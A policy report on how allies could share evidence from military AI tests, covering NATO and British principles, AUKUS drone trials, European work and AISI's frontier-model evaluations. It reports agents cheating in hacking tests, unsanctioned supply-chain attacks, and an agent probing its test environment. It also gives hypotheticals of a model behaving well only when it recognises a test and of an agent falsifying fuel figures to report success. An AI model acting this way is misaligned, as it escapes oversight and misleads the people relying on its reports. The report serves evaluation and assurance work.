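An ally could probably reuse much of the evidence from a British AI test, but none appears to have publicly committed to doing so. Britain and NATO largely agree on principles for military AI, but each country still chooses its own tests and pass marks. Armed forces already accept each other's evidence about ammunition and aircraft. Britain, Australia and the United States have exchanged AI models in joint trials since 2023, but they have published very little about how well the models worked.

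### How closely the principles match

The table compares the Ministry of Defence's five principles with NATO's six.

| Subject | Britain | NATO | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on people | Human-centricity: assess good and bad effects on everybody concerned | No separate principle | Britain only, although NATO's lawfulness principle refers to human rights law |
| Law | No separate principle, but the directive requires legal advice | Lawfulness | Same duty in a different place |
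| Accountability | Responsibility | Responsibility and accountability | Close |
| Control | Part of responsibility, with a separate duty to halt dangerous systems | Governability | Close in substance |
| Understanding | Understanding: design the system so that people understand it well enough for their role | Explainability and traceability | Partial, since NATO also mentions review methods and sources |
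| Bias | Bias and harm mitigation | Bias mitigation | Britain's is broader because it includes other harms |
| Reliability | Reliability: show that the system is reliable, robust and secure | Reliability: test it within defined uses throughout its life | Close, but NATO's is more specific |

The Ministry of Defence calls its principles "closely aligned with and complementary to" NATO's, which seems fair. Most of the differences affect only which principle a team files its evidence under. Proof that the army can switch off its vehicle detector, for example, would go under responsibility in Britain and governability in NATO.

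Two countries can share all these principles and still get very different results from the same detector. Suppose Finland wants to use the British Army's detector. British testers count a vehicle as found if the detector marks it in at least one picture, but Finnish testers score every picture separately. The drone takes five pictures of each vehicle, and the detector has an independent 40% chance of marking the vehicle in each one. The British score is then:

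1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92, or 92%

The Finnish score is 40%. The real gap would be smaller, because pictures taken moments apart tend to look alike. Neither country has made a mistake, since the British method suits an analyst who watches the whole flight and needs only one mark, while the Finnish method suits software that acts on single pictures. The countries might also disagree about the passing score or how many false alarms an analyst can tolerate.

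NATO's principles allow for one ally accepting another's test results. NATO wrote in 2021 that checks could take place at NATO level, national level or both. It also expected its AI test centres to develop best practices for members, and wanted security certification requirements that included "stress-testing". NATO's planned certification standard might have made national tests more alike.

### Britain's rules for importing and sharing AI

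If the British Army wanted to use a Finnish detector, JSP 936 would require its Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to make sure, personally or through delegates, that the detector met British policy. This requirement covers foreign data as well as foreign models, even if Britain trains the model further. The Ministry also requires a "Statement of AI Ethics Assurance" but does not specify whether the ally or the British organisation should write it.

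The rule is less strict when Britain shares its own AI with an ally or exports it. The RAISO "should" check "as far as possible" that the other country's use would be in line with British policy. Some difference is reasonable, because Britain can switch off a detector that its own soldiers use but cannot supervise Finnish drone crews. However, a misused export could do just as much harm. If Finland connected the detector to a weapon, the risks would be very different, and the directive does not require Britain to make Finland report such a change. Britain could still write that requirement into the sharing agreement.

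The Ministry's description of shared AI includes an AI system's outputs. Read literally, the import rule would therefore apply to a British headquarters that received marks placed on a shared map by a Finnish detector. Nobody could investigate each mark during a battle, so the RAISO would have to examine the detector before the two countries connected their networks.

British forces must also apply Britain's legal and ethical framework when they use AI abroad. The AI should suit the host country's laws and ethics too, where reasonably practicable, so the army would need to consider Norwegian rules before flying its detector over Norway.

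None of this prevents a RAISO from relying on an ally's test results, but the directive has no procedure for doing so. It does not list trusted foreign testers or set out how much weight a foreign certificate should carry. In 2024 the Ministry described the details of working with partners as "a live discussion".

### How allies share evidence about ammunition and aircraft

NATO has long used standardisation agreements, or STANAGs, to agree on common tests. In each one, member countries agree to implement a particular standard. NATO has hundreds of these agreements, including some that set common sizes, safety rules and tests so that countries can use each other's ammunition.

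To reach such an agreement under the latest edition of its procedures, NATO first approves the task of writing a standard, then the start of ratification, and finally publication. It also has a fast track for urgent needs. Each country decides whether to ratify a standard and can adopt it in whole or in part, "with or without reservations", according to the Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO*.

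A STANAG for testing vehicle detectors could settle whether scores count vehicles or pictures. But if Finland ratified it with a reservation about tests at dusk, Britain would need to know that before relying on a Finnish score. Britain would also need a reason to trust the people who carried out the test, because a common method only sets out how it should be done.

Military aviation deals with that problem through mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests or certificates without repeating them. The European Defence Agency's *EMAD R* (2025) sets out a recognition process for airworthiness (whether aircraft are safe to fly). The process is meant to let organisations in one country accept products and data approved in another without complete recertification.

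The process starts with each regulator answering a common set of questions about how it meets certain safety goals. The other countries then analyse the answers. At the start of 2015, Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain aimed to recognise one another by the end of January 2016. According to the UK Government, they concentrated on the regulators and on aircraft certification.

Recognition is limited in scope and time. Britain's recognition of the Australian regulator covers areas such as aircraft certification and production oversight. It runs from 11 August 2026 to 11 August 2030, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Recognised Military Airworthiness Regulators* (2026). The previous recognition was due to expire in September 2026, according to *MAA Recognised Military Airworthiness Regulators* (2025). Australia varies the scope by country. The table published by its Defence Aviation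 Safety Authority marks six categories for the Netherlands and one for South Korea.

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aviation, requires the team responsible for an aircraft to understand and assess even a recognised regulator's work before using it in a British approval. The team must also identify any differences that create a risk and decide what to do about them. This approach saves effort because the team can concentrate on the differences.

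### What would work for AI

Britain and Finland could copy much of this. They could agree on a set of questions about how each country tests AI, recognise each other's testers for one type of system, and renew the arrangement every few years. They could start with detectors that help analysts, and add AI in weapons only once they had more experience.

JSP 936 does not create an AI regulator like the one for aviation, so Finland would have to decide whether to trust the British Army, the supplier, a contractor or some combination of them. Britain could make this easier by naming one body to vouch for its test results.

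The number of assessments is another difficulty. If each of NATO's 32 members assessed the other 31 separately, they would need 992 assessments (32 × 31). If they all asked the same questions, each country would write only one set of answers, but the others would still have to read it. A few countries with similar equipment could start sooner than the whole alliance.

AI also changes faster than most aircraft, so recognition would have to cover how Britain checks updates. Britain could send Finland its retest results with every new version of the detector, and Finland could keep using the old version until it had read them.

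Secrecy is harder to deal with. Britain might refuse to share its test pictures because they show how it hides its vehicles, or because an enemy could practise on them if they leaked. Finland could not then check whether the pictures were varied enough. Britain could let Finnish testers inspect them at a secure site, or Finland could run the detector on its own secret pictures and share only the scores. The second option would also provide an independent check, although Finland would have to pay for it.

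### What the AUKUS trials have shown

The closest military cooperation on AI models that Britain has made public is with Australia and the United States. The three countries work together on advanced technology under Pillar II of their AUKUS security partnership.

Dstl organised the first AUKUS AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon airfield in England. The AUKUS countries flew drones as a joint swarm to find and track military targets. They retrained models in flight and exchanged them between countries, according to the UK Government's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that the countries ran their models on one another's drones. Forces News (2023) reported that the vehicles in the trial included British Warriors and a former Eastern Bloc BMP, and that the teams quickly updated joint models to include new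 targets.

At a trial in South Australia in late 2023, teams instead tested whether British and American robotic ground vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected in a contested environment, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). They wanted to find and fix weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors. This is useful assurance work because a robot that drives well in peacetime may stop when an enemy interferes with its sensors.

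The partners then took their drones to Project Convergence, an exercise hosted by the US Army. A joint team retrained AI models and put them on the aircraft, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, published in August 2024. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* describes one case in which a British drone detected opposing forces and another drone took detailed pictures to confirm the detection. An "AI officer" provided human oversight before an Australian drone carried out a simulated strike. In the same article, Kimberly Sablon, a senior Pentagon official, said that the three countries could now use any combination of their datasets, models and platforms. She said they could also collect data, train a model, test it and adapt to an unexpected threat in under ten hours.

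Ten hours would be impressive, but it leaves time for only a few flights at the rate of four a day assumed earlier. Most of the testing would probably have to use stored or simulated pictures, and its value would depend on how closely those pictures matched the new threat.

In 2025 the partners moved on to air, land and sea systems in Australia, where they used AI against a simulated amphibious landing. They also ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft to analyse sounds from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors used to detect submarines. The Australian Department of Defence reports that the algorithms let the forces find submarines faster than human operators could alone, but it does not give the number of false alarms.

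The latest drone trial ran for three weeks on Salisbury Plain in March 2026. Soldiers launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises, and searched for targets in woodland in almost continuous rain. They improved the models by repeatedly identifying and confirming targets. An Australian defence scientist said the partners could retrain models in the field and quickly exchange them "through common standards" (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) adds that the countries shared training data and worked on common rules for what a swarm may do.

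These trials show that the three countries can exchange models and run them on different drones. But the governments do not appear to have published error rates or a method for deciding when one partner should accept another's test results. The Salisbury Plain trial ended with assessed missions, which would have been a good source of error rates. A short public summary could give the number of targets the swarm missed before and after retraining, without revealing which ones.

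Exchanging models and data also creates a risk, because one type of camouflage may fool all three countries' detectors if they are trained on the same pictures. But the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns that unevenly shared data can make partners' systems behave differently in the same conditions, which could reduce trust. A sensible compromise might be to share most of the training pictures while each country keeps some test pictures secret.

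More formal common testing may follow at sea. The Royal Navy reported in *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes as they look ahead* (2026) that the partners planned to develop a common baseline for autonomous systems during 2026, along with an AUKUS "test and reference environment" that would simulate real operations. If all three countries tested the same software there, they could at least compare results.

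### What Europe is doing

The European Defence Agency (EDA) helps EU countries work together on defence. Its white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) tries to describe what trustworthy military AI requires. A working group from defence ministries, industry and research wrote it. EU defence ministries approved it in December 2024, according to Delft University of Technology's listing for the paper. It offers recommendations and "food for thought" rather than binding rules. Employees of Airbus, Thales and MBDA helped write it, so companies that might have to pass future tests helped to shape the advice.

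The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* numbers its properties of trustworthy AI up to 45, including robustness, traceability and sovereignty. It copies NATO's definition of governability word for word, which should help countries that belong to both organisations. But two countries could measure the same property differently. An annex with the same title suggests metrics. One entry recommends measuring delays, errors and deviations, and simulating attacks. Testers would still have to agree on how many errors to allow.

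The working group's method for developing AI could make evidence easier to share. Engineers test a model first on the computers where they built it, and then on the hardware that will run it in service. Finland could reuse more of the first results than the second, because the first do not depend on the British drone's processor.

The paper also covers urgent updates. In its example, an enemy covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, and the AI on a fighter aircraft no longer recognises them. The air force needs to retrain the model before the next day's mission, but may not have time to repeat every test. The working group writes that "new approaches need to be invented" for such cases, with help from the authorities that approve systems. It recommends "incremental qualification", in which a model passes through defined stages of testing before gradually entering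 live missions, but does not offer a finished procedure.

The agency already has a network of more than 300 military test centres, and the group wants a list of those suited to testing AI. Britain is outside the EU, but its aviation regulator uses the agency's airworthiness process, so Britain could in principle adopt a European process for AI too.

Germany's new AI framework focuses more on certifying a project's process, while Britain's directive focuses more on who accepts the remaining risk of a particular use. A German certificate could help a British RAISO judge whether a supplier handles updates properly, but the RAISO would still need to know how the detector performed in snow. A British file might contain that test result but lack the certificate a German official expected. The countries could solve this by exchanging both the process evidence and the test results.

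### Offering the British detector to Finland

Suppose version 3.2 of the detector found 190 of 200 vehicles in open snow during British trials. Finland wants to use it in both open snow and snowy forest, with a different drone and camera.

| British evidence | Could Finland reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Records of where the training pictures came from | Yes, if Britain lets Finnish reviewers see them |
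| Scores on stored pictures of open snow | Mostly, if both countries count misses in the same way |
| Flights over open snow | Partly, after a check with the Finnish drone and camera |
| Speed tests on the British drone's processor | No, if the Finnish processor is different |
| Trials of the iced-lens warning | No, unless the lens and sensor are the same |
| Trials with British analysts | Only as a guide, since Finnish analysts may have different training and workloads |
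| Known weaknesses, such as vehicles under nets | Yes, and Finland should ask for these first |
| British risk rating and approval | No, because Finland must make its own decision |

Finland could start with a short check of 40 vehicles in open snow. If the British result of 95% held for Finland's equipment, the detector should find about 38. If it found only 30, Finland would have good reason to stop and look for the cause. If the results are independent, a detector that finds 95% of vehicles would find 30 or fewer in only about one in 50,000 such checks.

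Finland would need to run a full test in the forest because Britain has no evidence for it. It might require the detector to find at least 90% of vehicles and test it on 200, allowing no more than 12 misses. A detector that found only 90% would have about a 3% chance of passing, while one that found 95% would have about an 80% chance. With the shorter check in open snow, Finland would use 240 vehicles in total instead of 400, or 40% fewer. Finland would still have to test the warning and the analysts.

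If Finland then retrained the detector on forest pictures and offered the improved version to Britain, Britain's strict import rule would apply. The RAISO would have to check the Finnish data and retraining, even though the original model was British. The army would also have to repeat its own tests in open snow.

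## Do countries share a way of testing the most advanced models?

Countries share some methods and software for testing the most advanced AI models, but they have not agreed on what a model must do to pass. An international network of government institutes ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. No defence body appears to have taken part. The Ministry of Defence and NATO test for different things from these institutes, although many of the methods would suit both.

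Advanced models, also called frontier models, are the most capable general-purpose models. The term here includes agents, which are programs built on such models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

### A high score can be bad news

The army wants its vehicle detector to get a high score, but a high score is worrying when the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can break into a computer network.

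This affects which testing mistakes are dangerous. If the army tests the detector with a badly focused camera, the score will be too low and the army may reject a good product. If AISI gives a hacking agent too little computing time, the score will also be too low, but AISI may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. Evaluators of advanced models therefore try to get the best possible performance from a model, while military testers try to reproduce the conditions of use.

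| Subject | Testing the detector for the army | Testing an advanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One use in stated conditions | Anything a user might ask for |
| Performance | Does it find enough vehicles in snow? | Could it help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon? |
| Robustness | Does it cope with dusk or an iced lens? | Do its safeguards hold when a user rewords a forbidden request? |
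| Security | Can an enemy fool it with paint? | Can instructions hidden in a file take over an agent? |
| Unintended aims | No specific test | Does it cheat, hide what it can do or take actions nobody asked for? |
| Law and responsibility | Is the use lawful, and who answers for it? | Mostly left to whoever uses the model |
| Bias | Does it mistake one country's tractors for tanks? | Outside AISI's work |

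The last row reflects a political decision. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, a minister explained in 2025 that the institute would focus on the most serious risks and leave bias to other government programmes. A report from the institute that found no problems would therefore still leave part of the Ministry's own ethical assessment undone.

The gap on the military side is in the row on unintended aims. Neither JSP 936 nor NATO's principles specifically require testers to check whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, or whether it would hide an ability. This hardly matters for the detector, which can only put marks on a picture, but it does matter for an agent with access to a headquarters' files. The general duty to halt a system that misbehaves would cover such an agent, but only after somebody noticed the misbehaviour.

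### Methods that suit both

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The army's red team might paint a tank. The red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for "jailbreaks", or ways to make a model ignore its safeguards. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an automated attack from February 2026 that produces jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Both teams should report how much time and skill they used to look for weaknesses.

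People in both fields also worry about tampering with training data. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that this may be easier than people had believed.

The "safety cases" that AISI has worked on since 2024 are also very close to the Ministry's assurance cases, so a Dstl engineer should be able to read one and look for defeaters.

Statistics carry over less easily, because an advanced model may not behave the same way in tests as in service. The earlier calculation, in which 299 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, assumes that it does. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

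Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 0.25% of tests (0.05 × 0.05), so its chance of getting through 299 tests without a fault is 0.9975^299, or about 47%. If it did, the testers would report that it fails less than 1% of the time, when its true failure rate in service is 5%. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly. Making the tests harder to recognise, or monitoring the agent's real work, would be better.

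### What AISI has found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff. It uses different methods for different dangers. For chemistry and biology, it compares how well models and PhD-level experts write laboratory instructions. For autonomy, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes giving agents simplified versions of two worrying tasks: speeding up AI research and copying themselves onto other computers. For hacking, AISI uses short puzzles and longer simulated attacks on a network. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the longer simulated attacks.

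Some of the latest results are about models doing things nobody asked for. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim by tampering with software the victim relies on.

AISI also had an incident during a routine hacking test, when agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. AISI has since improved the security of its test environment but says more work remains.

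The AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) gave its overall view in a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI concludes that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but is "highly uncertain" about this. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes another passage, in which AISI sees "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

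The letter is a forecast rather than a test result, and AISI hedges it heavily. Even so, the Ministry of Defence should not assume that safeguards that worked in one model will work in its more capable successor.

### Who decides whether AISI can test a model?

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally require a company to hand over a model. Companies submit models voluntarily, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that in September 2026 neither company would give AISI its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

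The White House was also partly responsible. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that it had asked the companies to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

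The delay lasted only seventeen days, but it showed that an ally's government can interrupt British testing. That is awkward for the Ministry of Defence, which hopes to run American models on its secret networks. The interruption would matter less if Britain could see the American results while it waited. America's own arrangements also depend on cooperation, because its framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

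AISI can test open-weight models more freely, since anybody can download them. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

### Three joint tests

The network behind the joint tests began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All three AUKUS countries belong. Most of NATO's other members take part only through the EU, and six, including Norway and Turkey, are in neither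 the EU nor the network.

The tests became more ambitious over time:

- November 2024: the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on a single general-purpose model, described in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).
- February 2025: Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
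- July 2025: the network published a test of agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test in detail. The test's main purpose was to improve testing methods, so the paper calls the models only A, B, C and D. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, which used 158 tasks, half for each risk, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks asked outright for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap. For example, an agent might open a file and find an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In some leak tasks, the agent had to notice a danger for itself, such as a password in a batch of tweets it was supposed to post.

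Model A, a large model with closed weights, and Model B, a smaller one with open weights, acted as agents. Models C and D judged what the agents did, and people then checked the judgements. All the tools were simulated, which made the test less realistic but meant an agent that fell for a trap could not send real money.

Refusing counted as a pass on harmful tasks and a failure on harmless ones, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything. Military testers could copy this rule.

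AISI led the hacking part. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Seah and colleagues describe the participants as AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices", and name no defence ministry or military laboratory. They list 70 contributors without giving their employers, so a defence scientist may have helped. The United States is not listed among the participants in the second and third tests, although it helped lead the first and many of the leading developers are American.

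### How the set-up changes the score

Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores because they set up the test differently. Some of the differences are in how they count results. Suppose an agent passes 110 of the 158 tasks and fails 32, and technical faults spoil the other 16. In the joint exercise, the score was the number of passes divided by all the tasks, which gives 70%. An institute that left out the spoiled tasks would report 77%.

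Cheating causes a similar problem. If an agent solves 30 of 50 hacking puzzles, but solves 6 of those by finding an answer file left on the test computer, its score could be 60% or 48%, depending on whether those 6 count. The higher score overstates its skill at the intended puzzles, but the lower one omits the agent's tendency to look for shortcuts, which testers should want to know about.

Computing power may matter more than either. Standard tests limit how much of it an agent can use. AISI found that raising the limit changes an agent's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast AI appears to be advancing. The research organisation FAR.AI noted in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), its summary of a July workshop, that some evaluations use only a fraction of the computing power available in real deployment. A country that used a low limit could honestly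 report that a model was safe while an ally using a higher limit reported that it was not.

Tests that give a model similar scores may still produce different answers. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in such things as the instructions and examples given to the model. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the eight set-ups did not all choose the same topic for 24.3% of the questions. On 191 questions, all eight agreed with one another but disagreed with the human coders.

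The model is old and the subject is civilian, but the lesson applies to a headquarters that uses AI to sort intelligence reports. Two allies could run the same model, report the same accuracy and still sort some reports differently. They should compare how each system sorted individual reports, as well as the totals. They should also check a sample by hand, because the two systems could agree and both be wrong.

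Better models make all this harder. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, reported on 20 November 2026 that capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. It uses a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's mainly software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

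One difficulty is that comparing models with people takes a lot of skilled work. If one person attempts each of 100 tasks that take 27 hours each, that is 2,700 hours, or well over a year for one full-time employee. The horizon would double several times before that person finished. Countries that shared human results could at least avoid paying for them twice.

### The case for defence assurance as common ground

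Defence could help countries agree on testing because armed forces already have a reason to test AI. Soldiers have to rely on AI products, sometimes with lives at stake, so they have reason to want evidence that the products work, whatever they think about the future of AI.

The same test can therefore appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose an officer asks an agent to plan a supply convoy that uses less than 10,000 litres of fuel. The agent cannot find a suitable route, so it changes the fuel figures in the spreadsheet and reports success. An officer who thinks talk of runaway AI is nonsense would still pay for a test that catches this, because the lorries could run out of fuel halfway. A researcher who fears that AI will escape human control would also pay for it, because they see an early example of a model pursuing a score instead of what its user wanted.

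Shared vocabulary would also help. An AISI finding would be more useful to defence engineers if it stated the version, conditions and computing limit in terms they already use, such as operational design domain, assurance case and residual risk. Some words, such as "capability", would still need care, because defence buyers use it to mean something to acquire, while AISI often uses it to mean a danger to measure.

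Facilities are a more practical reason for civilian evaluators and armed forces to work together. AISI's incident showed how important it is to keep test agents away from real networks. Armed forces have experience of running isolated networks, and some of the cyber ranges available to NATO were built for practising attacks. Civilian evaluators could use these ranges for their riskiest tests, and military staff would learn the evaluators' methods in return. The Ministry's work with AISI would be an obvious place to try this.

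People could still disagree about what to do with the results, but they would be working from the same figures. If an agent altered the spreadsheet in 2% of trials, the officer might add a human check and carry on, while the researcher might want the developer to stop.

### Secrecy, speed and missing rules

The most obvious objection is that armed forces will not publish what fools their systems. As with the vehicle detector, they could keep the test cases secret and share only the scores, but an ally would then have to trust whoever ran the test. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. A defence laboratory could run Inspect on an isolated network with its own tasks. Civilian testing also involves secrecy, and Liam Byrne, a member of the committee that questioned Burnham,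 complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

Others worry that testing will slow a country down while its rivals field AI faster. The worry is reasonable, since a model may be replaced before a year-long test of it ends. Testers can reduce the delay with tools such as optstop, which AISI released in 2026. It ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where uncertainty is high. Testing can also show how far ahead or behind a rival is. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. A government that knows this has less reason to skip its own tests out of fear that it is behind. But a result showing that a rival had caught up would increase the pressure to skip them.

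The EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law among the allies, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European regulators cannot use it to make armies test their AI. Armies can still ask for civilian test results, though the Act does not require them to, and many military tools run on models that companies also sell to civilians. For example, if a company tests how its general model handles hidden instructions in files before selling it in Europe, an army that adds the model to a planning tool can ask for those results and test only what it has changed.

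The last objection, that shared principles mean little without thresholds, is largely correct, and civilian rules have the same weakness. Yorke also examined 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services. The documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to the organisations using the AI. Countries can still make progress by agreeing on how to count failures before they agree on how many to allow. Britain might accept an agent that leaks a secret in one of 1,000 trials while France allows only one in 10,000, and both could use the same results if there were enough trials.

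### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States and China did not sign. It is unclear whether it covers military use. Even if it does, "where appropriate" would let a defence ministry decide that outside testing was inappropriate.

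The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on it during its presidency of the group in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

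The announcement does not mention military use. Independent checks on developers would still help armed forces indirectly, since they buy from some of the same companies. But the checks may not be compulsory. In October, the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, but hoped that good practice could later inform formal standards.

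The G20 would be a poor place to agree on military testing, because Russia and China are members and no NATO country would want to show them its results. Without waiting for a G20 compact, NATO or the AUKUS partners could take whatever civilian standards AISI publishes, add tests for military conditions and run the tests in their own secure laboratories.
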